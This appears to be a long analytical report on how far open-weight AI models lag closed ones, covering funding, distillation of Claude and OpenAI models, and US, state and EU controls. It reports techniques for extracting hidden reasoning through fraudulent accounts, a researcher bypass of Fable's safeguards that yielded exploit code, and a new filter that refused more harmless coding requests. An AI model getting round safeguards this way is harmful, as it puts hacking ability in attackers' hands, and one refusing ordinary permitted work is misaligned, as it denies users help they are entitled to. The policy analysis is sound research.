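The talks haven't stopped publication so far. Moonshot and Zhipu have published the weights of three leading models since Potkin's report. Beijing has reasons to let this continue, since withholding the models would lose it the influence it wants and help American competitors. It could change course if officials came to see an open model as a weapon that others could use against China. Some officials were already deeply worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to Chinese software.

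The United States has put much less public money into open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science at the research institute Ai2, about half of what Zhipu spent on research and development in the first six months of 2026. The House committees now want the United States to build an alternative to Chinese models. Lambert expects other wealthy countries to turn to open models too, as their only way to get a foothold in AI. Most would start from someone else's model, though, and few could afford to train one close to the frontier.

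### A temporary subsidy or a changing set of funders

Sceptics think investors and the Chinese state are subsidising today's open models and will eventually stop. Zhipu's losses support this view, as do the stricter licences and Meta's retreat after Llama 4. Lambert expects the crowded market to push many small and mid-sized developers into a niche or a different business. DeepSeek's large price rise in August could also be a sign that cheap access was never meant to last.

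But higher prices don't mean a company is about to stop publishing its models. DeepSeek and Zhipu both raised prices for their own services, and Zhipu then published its next model. A developer that charges enough to cover its costs depends less on subsidies and can more easily pay for another open model. The clearest warning would be a leading developer withholding the weights of its best model, as Alibaba has sometimes done.

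Experience so far suggests that new funders will replace old ones. Meta paid for the leading open models in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba took over in 2025, and Moonshot and Zhipu led by the middle of 2026. Amazon, which had never published the weights of a model it developed itself, joined them in December. These companies have different motives, so a change that drives one away may attract another. If strong Chinese models disappeared, for example, Nvidia and the cloud companies would have more reason to fund American ones.

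This history is short, though, and the models were much cheaper. Zhipu was spending about $630 million a year on research in the first half of 2026. If that had to triple every year for Zhipu to keep up, it would need $1.9 billion in 2027, $5.7 billion in 2028 and $17 billion in 2029. The $4 billion from its July share sale would run out during 2028, not counting any profit from sales. Even DeepSeek's $16 billion would run out during 2029 at the same rate of spending. Tripling may be too pessimistic, since Zhipu's spending rose by only a third over the past year, but startups will still need much more revenue or another round of funding from generous investors.

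Large cloud and chip companies could pay such sums for longer, but they also have the most to gain from waiting for someone else to pay. Funders are therefore likely to become fewer and to include more large companies, and those that remain will probably charge more for commercial use. Publication can continue, but fewer developers will be available to take over when one quits.

### How many funders a steady lag needs

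The lag depends only on the best open model, so one committed developer could in principle keep it steady. It would have to publish every new flagship and increase its spending as fast as the leaders do. A dozen companies publishing small or outdated models wouldn't be a substitute.

More funders shorten the average lag, because less time passes between major releases. If each new model is 3 months behind at release and the next arrives T months later, the average lag is 3 + T/2 months. One developer publishing every 6 months produces an average lag of 6 months. A second developer publishing halfway between those releases would reduce it to 4.5 months, and four evenly spaced developers would reduce it to 3.75.

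The main benefit of having several funders is that open models can keep being published if one funder quits. Suppose each has a one in three chance of quitting in the next year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that nobody will be publishing is then 33% with one funder and about 4% with three. But Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all answer to the same government. If there is also a 20% chance that it stops all of them at once, the risk rises to 23%. A fourth Chinese developer would only reduce it to 21%, while an American one that was equally likely to quit would reduce it to 8%. These probabilities are invented, but any large risk of a Chinese ban makes another funder outside China more valuable than another one inside it.

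So the forecast of a steady lag holds only if there is always at least one committed funder, and it is much more likely to hold with two or three that don't depend on the same government. Amazon is the best candidate outside China, although it has published only one such model, Ergo. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was nearly four months further behind at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and Amazon continued, the lag at release would grow by about that much and could then hold steady.

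## How much open developers learn from closed models

Open models would cost their funders more if developers had to work everything out for themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the training compute. One possible reason is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale without permission. If they are right that much of open models' progress comes from distillation, closed developers have more control over the gap between open and closed models than they would otherwise.

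### What distillation copies

The original distillation method, from 2015, needs access to the internals of the stronger model, called the teacher. At each word, the weaker model, or student, learns the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) points out that outsiders can't do this through a company's paid interface, because it doesn't reveal those probabilities. People now use the word "distillation" for a simpler method, in which a developer sends the teacher many tasks, collects its answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights and can have a completely different design.

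The teacher can also help less directly. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes developers using stronger models to create practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A good grader is especially valuable for work that a simple program can't check, such as converting a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking anything.

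Copying another model's skills takes less compute than discovering them independently, because reinforcement learning depends on successful attempts. A model that solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 tries needs about 1,000 tries to produce each success it can learn from. If it first trains on solutions from a model whose developer has already done that long search, and this raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten tries.

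The technique is also common and often legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same with its models. Ai2 used other developers' models to help train its open Olmo 3. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. The dispute is mainly about permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and closed developers' terms usually forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models.

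### Other ways knowledge spreads

Open developers also read papers, hire people who have worked elsewhere, and learn from rivals' products what is possible. A closed developer can limit distillation by controlling who uses its service, but its former employees still know its methods, and selling a new capability shows rivals that it can be built.

A student model can learn how to plan a long coding job from a teacher model's answers, but those answers reveal little about how to build the student. *正听* (2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), credits Kimi K3's quality to new designs for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. It says these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Moonshot couldn't have copied such designs from Claude's answers. But even low estimates of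 the whole field's yearly improvement are slightly higher than 2.5-fold, so the gain would have helped Moonshot keep its place but doesn't explain how it moved closer to the leaders. A company can also invent a better design and then train a model that uses it on another company's outputs.

American companies also learn from open models. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Anysphere built a version of its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's models. The coding company Cognition trained its SWE-2 model from Kimi K3.

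### The allegations

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 letter to American lawmakers, writing that China was "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the activity to the three companies with high confidence, and in some cases to particular researchers or senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax's activity was under way, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

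In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Xiaomi, of distilling Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

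Lambert estimated the February totals in tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The table applies the same assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

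For comparison, Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, so MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough to make a difference in training. DeepSeek collected little, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee went further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees received classified briefings, so they may have evidence that isn't public. They also consulted American AI developers, which compete with the accused companies. The public figures show that Chinese companies used Claude heavily, but not how much this improved their models.

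China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless in April, and in July its commerce ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and accused the United States of "AI hegemony", Caixin Global reports.

### Whether Moonshot distilled Fable

The commerce ministry was responding to a more specific charge from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot hadn't commented. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) objected that there was no evidence for the claim.

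Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought the timing made it nearly impossible. Fable had been on general sale only since 1 July, and nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

But Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers therefore had about 18 days of access to Fable in total before K3 appeared.

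The June window weakens Hancock's argument. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, three days would yield about 9 million, more than twice as many as Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February, and Moonshot would have had almost five weeks to train on them. That is enough time for a late round of post-training, but not for Fable to have shaped K3's pre-training, which had to come first.

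Later disclosures don't settle the question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is consistent with Kratsios's claim but doesn't show how much any model learned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot but didn't offer hard evidence. Anything collected in July would have come too late to help K3 much, but it could have helped with K3.1 Pro, which went on sale in October.

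Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks distillation played a role in K3 but not the main one. Lambert also doubts that it explains the model's quality. He argues that anyone can train on the outputs of K3 or GLM, so if copying answers were enough, many other developers would already have matched those models.

Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* gives this view a little support. On more than 1,000 tasks, K3 was stronger in terminal work and symbolic mathematics, while Fable was stronger in web work and data visualisation. If K3 were a close copy of Fable, their strengths should have been more similar. But Fireworks sells access to K3, and a model that learned only some skills from Fable could show the same pattern.

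### What experiments have measured

The clearest public comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. One version learned by trial and error through large-scale reinforcement learning and scored 47.0% on a hard American school mathematics contest. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a method called distillation, and scored 72.6%. R1 itself, a much larger model, scored 79.8%. Distillation therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between the first version and R1, and it took much less computing. However, DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

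More recent tests measure how much a student model gains from a teacher model's written reasoning. Closed developers usually hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries, then tested both on fixing real software bugs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security work, and that it persisted after a little reinforcement learning. Hiding the full reasoning evidently limits what a student can learn, but one that scores 71.8% after training on summaries may still have learned a lot.

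None of these experiments shows what distillation adds to a flagship model like Kimi K3, which has its own extensive post-training. Lambert gives two reasons to expect it to add less there. First, training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Second, in large-scale reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating the student's own attempts, and the student has to learn from those rather than from a teacher's answers.

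Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained five or six points on many tests after Cognition trained it further with reinforcement learning. On an established test of terminal work, K3 scored 88.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On a newer version of the test, K3 scored 21.5%, Cognition's improved model 27.3% and Fable 55.8%.

A student model that had copied Fable's answers to familiar tasks without acquiring its broader ability might get these results, but so might a model that had practised for the older test. The closed model Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% and 20.3%, almost the same as K3. This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because Musk testified that Grok's developer has also distilled other companies' models.

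### Evidence that could separate copying from independent progress

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a closed model's outputs and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' base models nor their data, and that repeating a full training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders could run smaller experiments, but the results may not hold for the largest models.

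CNAS nevertheless thinks the effect must be large, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't spend so much effort on something that didn't work. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts". But distillation is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it helps only a little. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges with Claude would have cost $2.6 million to $6.5 million, compared with the $142 million it spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

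The amount each company took from Claude also doesn't match the quality of its models. Alibaba took the most, yet Moonshot and Zhipu have the best Chinese open models. DeepSeek took just over a hundredth as much as MiniMax but trained one of China's strongest models. If distillation were the main source of progress, the companies that took the most should have better models than they do. The comparison is rough because it counts only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and a company could also have learned from other American models or from Chinese models trained on Claude's outputs.

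Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced it. That would be strong evidence of independent progress if Zhipu had used no other American models, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Fable, a model in the same class as Mythos, had also been on sale for most of July and August, though with safeguards on hacking requests.

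Technical markers could at least show whether copying took place. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrote a teacher model's reasoning so that a student model trained on it would carry a detectable signature. A signature in an open model would show that its developer had used the teacher's outputs, but not what the model could have done without them.

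### What dependence would mean for the forecasts

A developer that relied entirely on a closed model's outputs could get close to that model but would find it very hard to surpass it. If the developer needed three months to turn those outputs into a new model, it would always be at least three months behind the best model on sale. If the closed developer also kept each new model to itself for four months, the follower would be seven months behind the best model in existence, but published measurements would still show a three-month lag.

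Open developers who depend on closed models would also slow down whenever closed developers did. If closed developers stopped releasing better models for a year, dependent open developers would catch up with the last release and then stall, while independent ones would keep improving and take the lead. We can't tell from current measurements which kind open developers are, because closed models have kept improving.

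A model distilled from another can sometimes outperform it. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from early versions of Opus. An open developer could similarly get ahead by distilling several closed models and adding its own reinforcement learning. But to stay ahead, it would need a source of progress that didn't depend on those models.

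Partial dependence is more likely, and its effect on the lag may be modest. In the earlier example of a threefold saving in compute, losing distillation completely would lengthen the lag by a little over three months, and losing half the saving would add about two. Either increase would happen only once, and the lag could then hold steady again, so cutting off distillation wouldn't by itself make the lag keep growing.

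### The new defences

Closed developers began trying to block distillation on a large scale in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October Anthropic announced that it had reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. It now stops newer API accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation, blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and bans offending accounts, sometimes within two hours. In November OpenAI reported that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

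The defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and it warns on a help page that some legitimate products may need changes. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated job is going wrong.

A large cut in the data collected may also cause a smaller drop in what student models learn. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total. Developers also keep the data they already have, and Anthropic expects distillers to move to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences.

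The defences have had no visible effect on open models so far. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale eleven days after Anthropic's announcement, and by Raschka's measure it was closer to the leading closed models at release than Kimi K3 had been. But Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the defences were fully in place, so this is weak evidence about how well they work. The next flagships from Moonshot and Zhipu will be a better test. If they trail by five or six months at release instead of two or three, distillation was probably important. A change of a few weeks would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation between releases.

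## What controls on frontier developers alone can achieve

Closed developers can slow their followers somewhat by guarding their models' outputs. Governments have mostly focused on the closed developers, through reporting laws, testing agreements and, in June 2026, an order that took two models offline. How much these controls achieve depends on how soon someone else publishes a similar model.

### What the approach rests on

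The frontier still consists of a handful of companies, few enough for a government to deal with directly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and a few others also developing frontier models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks.

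Regulators also need to know who is training such a model, and very large training runs are hard to hide. At the chip speed and rental price used in the earlier cost estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 52,000 H800 chips for three months and cost about $225 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 5,200 chips for the same period and cost about $22 million. Many more companies can manage a run of that size, and it attracts less attention.

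For these controls to work, closed models also have to be far enough ahead of open ones. If open models are three years behind, a rule that stops closed models from helping people exploit unknown software flaws can keep such help from most criminals for three years. If they are six months behind, the rule mainly gives software makers six months to prepare. If open models have caught up, it mostly leads people to use them instead, though it could still prevent some impulsive misuse by people who don't bother to switch.

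### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Every such developer must publish basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

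SB 53 applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a company that publishes the weights of a large enough model has the same duties as one that sells access. In practice, the two thresholds exclude most open developers. The legislature knowingly left them out to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

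New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds and much the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new state office can write further rules. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so it could apply to foreign developers. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace such state rules.

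Both states' laws require developers to describe their safety measures and follow them. Neither state requires a licence or gives officials a routine power to block a release. The laws can expose a careless company, but they don't by themselves stop anyone from gaining access to a dangerous capability.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. This applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

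Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare most of the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

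The EU AI Act binds any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. In principle it covers Moonshot as well as OpenAI, so it is only partly a control on frontier developers alone. It is weaker against open models once they are published, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but the company can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

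### What the compute thresholds miss

The table compares the earlier estimates of training compute with both thresholds. It adds Llama 3.1, for which Meta published its own figure.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| GLM-5 (open) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
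| A model about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (open) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

California's threshold excludes every open model in the table. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, it would also have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, had the law been in force then. The European threshold covers the largest open models but not three that were among the best of their time.

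Post-training could change some of these results. GLM-5 would cross the European threshold if Zhipu added about 50% more compute. GLM-5.3 had far more post-training than its predecessors, so it may be above that threshold, but outsiders can't tell because Zhipu hasn't published the amount. California's threshold is nearly 15 times GLM-5's original compute.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to ability every year. Suppose methods become ten times more efficient annually, and a closed model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Six months later, a follower could match it with about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. After a year, the follower would need only 10²⁵ FLOP and would also avoid the European presumption.

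Open developers' compute is growing too. A developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year and increased its compute fivefold annually would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 months. Amazon, Meta and Alibaba already have far more than $500 million in revenue, and Zhipu may pass that amount for 2026 if its sales stayed at their summer level. The state laws could therefore apply to some open developers by 2028, though California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets there.

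But the threshold may change. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes models at the frontier. If the legislature raises the threshold as leading developers use more compute, models half a year behind could stay exempt however dangerous they become.

### The American testing framework

The federal government relies on cooperation instead. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to set up a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted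 partners, which the government helps choose. Under its own terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably be covered, while American open-weight models are exempt unless they make a leap in ability.

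That exemption looked temporary from the start. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level ability, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). Outsiders have had no official text to check this against, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information found the administration still refusing to release information about it in early November.

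Including open models in a voluntary scheme would mainly affect American developers such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. It would do little about the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said such a scheme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

The word "voluntary" is also open to doubt. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress calls this licensing in practice, with no public standards and no clear way to appeal. A White House official told CNBC that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), but by then the government had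 forced one company to take its models offline.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security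 concern.

The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Since Fable and Mythos share a model, officials had some reason to worry that a way around the safeguards would give the public access to Mythos's hacking skills.

But weaker models also had the skills described in the report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the company gave them the same tasks, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, found the same flaws, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, and it published the account only after the government had agreed to lift the order. Still, the results are plausible,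 because the report mostly involved the ordinary work of finding and fixing flaws.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Open models already matched closed ones on the abilities in Amazon's report, so the order couldn't keep those abilities from anyone. Foreign users who lost Fable could still download Kimi K2.7. Mythos 5 had much greater abilities that no open model could match in June, but only vetted defenders had been using it, so only they lost access. The order did lead to a better filter on Fable, but a warning might have achieved that without taking the models offline.

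Five Democratic senators later argued that such unpredictable orders push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that the unpredictability made things worse, but thought price and the freedom to customise models mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). We can't tell from usage figures who is right. The open-weight share on Vercel's service more than doubled between late June and late August, but Fable was available again for nearly all of that time, and Kimi K3 came out in the middle of it.

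When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable's return, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," arguing that the rest of the world wouldn't follow America's rules. His argument is strong against controls that slow American companies without making anyone safer, but weaker against those that give defenders time to prepare.

### Preparation time and Project Glasswing

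The best example of using a lead to prepare is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. They had 143 days to prepare between Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, which gave anyone with enough hardware a roughly similar ability.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws. After each discovery, someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it, and then every user has to install it. If the partners had found all 10,000 flaws in the first week, and the software's maintainers could fix 1,500 a month (an invented figure), about 3,000 would still have been unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out.

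Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A fix released in the last weeks of the preparation time may therefore leave users who are slow to update worse off than before.

Most of the world's defenders weren't partners. The June executive order tried to spread the benefit by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in which government and industry would share the work of scanning for flaws and distributing fixes. Gold Eagle started in mid-July, when about 70% of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 had already passed.

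The government's own testing can use up preparation time too. If officials keep a model to themselves for 30 days before trusted partners get it, and open developers are progressing independently towards the same ability, the partners lose one of the roughly five months they have to prepare. They lose less if open developers can't start copying the ability until the model goes on sale, because the testing then delays those developers as well.

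Preparation time helps most against threats that people can fix permanently, such as a flaw in a browser. It helps less against fraud, which exploits people's trust, or against biological weapons, where vaccines and better detection can take years. A steady six-month lag could therefore be quite valuable against one threat and nearly worthless against another.

### If the frontier slows down

Controls strong enough to slow the leading developers can also shorten open developers' lag behind them. Suppose open developers are four months behind, and a new rule cuts the leaders' progress to half speed. Open developers who rely on their own research would continue at full speed, gaining half a month on the leaders every month and catching up after eight months.

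When the leaders slow down, followers catch up after **L ÷ (f − s)** months, where L is the lag in months, and f and s are the followers' and leaders' speeds as fractions of the normal rate. If the leaders slow to half speed, followers that don't learn from closed models keep their normal speed and close a six-month lag in a year. If losing new closed models to learn from slows followers to three-quarters speed, they need 16 months to close a four-month lag. If they slow as much as the leaders do, they never catch up.

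The slowdown affects when a dangerous ability arrives as well. Take an ability that leaders would normally have reached three months from now:

| | Leaders reach it | Open models reach it | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months |
| Leaders at half speed, independent followers | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |
| Leaders at half speed, followers at three-quarters speed | Month 6 | Month 9.3 | 3.3 months |
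| Leaders at half speed, followers copy each advance four months later | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |

If followers work independently, the slowdown doesn't delay when anyone can download a model with the ability, and it leaves defenders only one month to work with a closed model that has it. Society still gains three months before anybody has the ability, and researchers could use that time to improve safeguards. If followers copy everything, the slowdown delays the ability for everyone and leaves defenders' preparation time unchanged.

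Open developers probably fall somewhere in between, since they seem to depend on closed models for only part of their progress. The last part of the gap would be the hardest to close, because they would have to pay for larger training runs and find more of the advances themselves. A long slowdown would therefore probably narrow the gap a good deal, but open models might not take the lead.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a slowdown of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

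If leaders pause at a limit for three months, independent followers four months behind will still be a month behind when the leaders move on. If proving the safeguards takes six months, followers that haven't joined the agreement can pass the limit two months before the leaders. An agreement among American closed developers alone could therefore manage short pauses, but long ones would need the leading open developers to take part.

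OpenAI's suggested yardstick, perplexity, raises a further problem. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's perplexity, because the weights give access to all the probabilities, but only after the model is public.

A limit on perplexity could also miss the abilities that worry people most. GLM-5.3 got much better at building exploits mostly through post-training, which needn't make a model better at predicting text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has also recently helped open developers keep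 up.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if competitors don't match them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed this if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic included a similar provision in its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reasoning that its own model would then add little to the danger.

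If anyone can download a model that will write a certain kind of exploit, refusing to write it on a closed service mostly inconveniences honest customers. This holds only for abilities the open model has, so GLM-5.3's release might justify looser rules for the tasks that model does well, but not for the more advanced attacks that only Mythos 5 can carry out.

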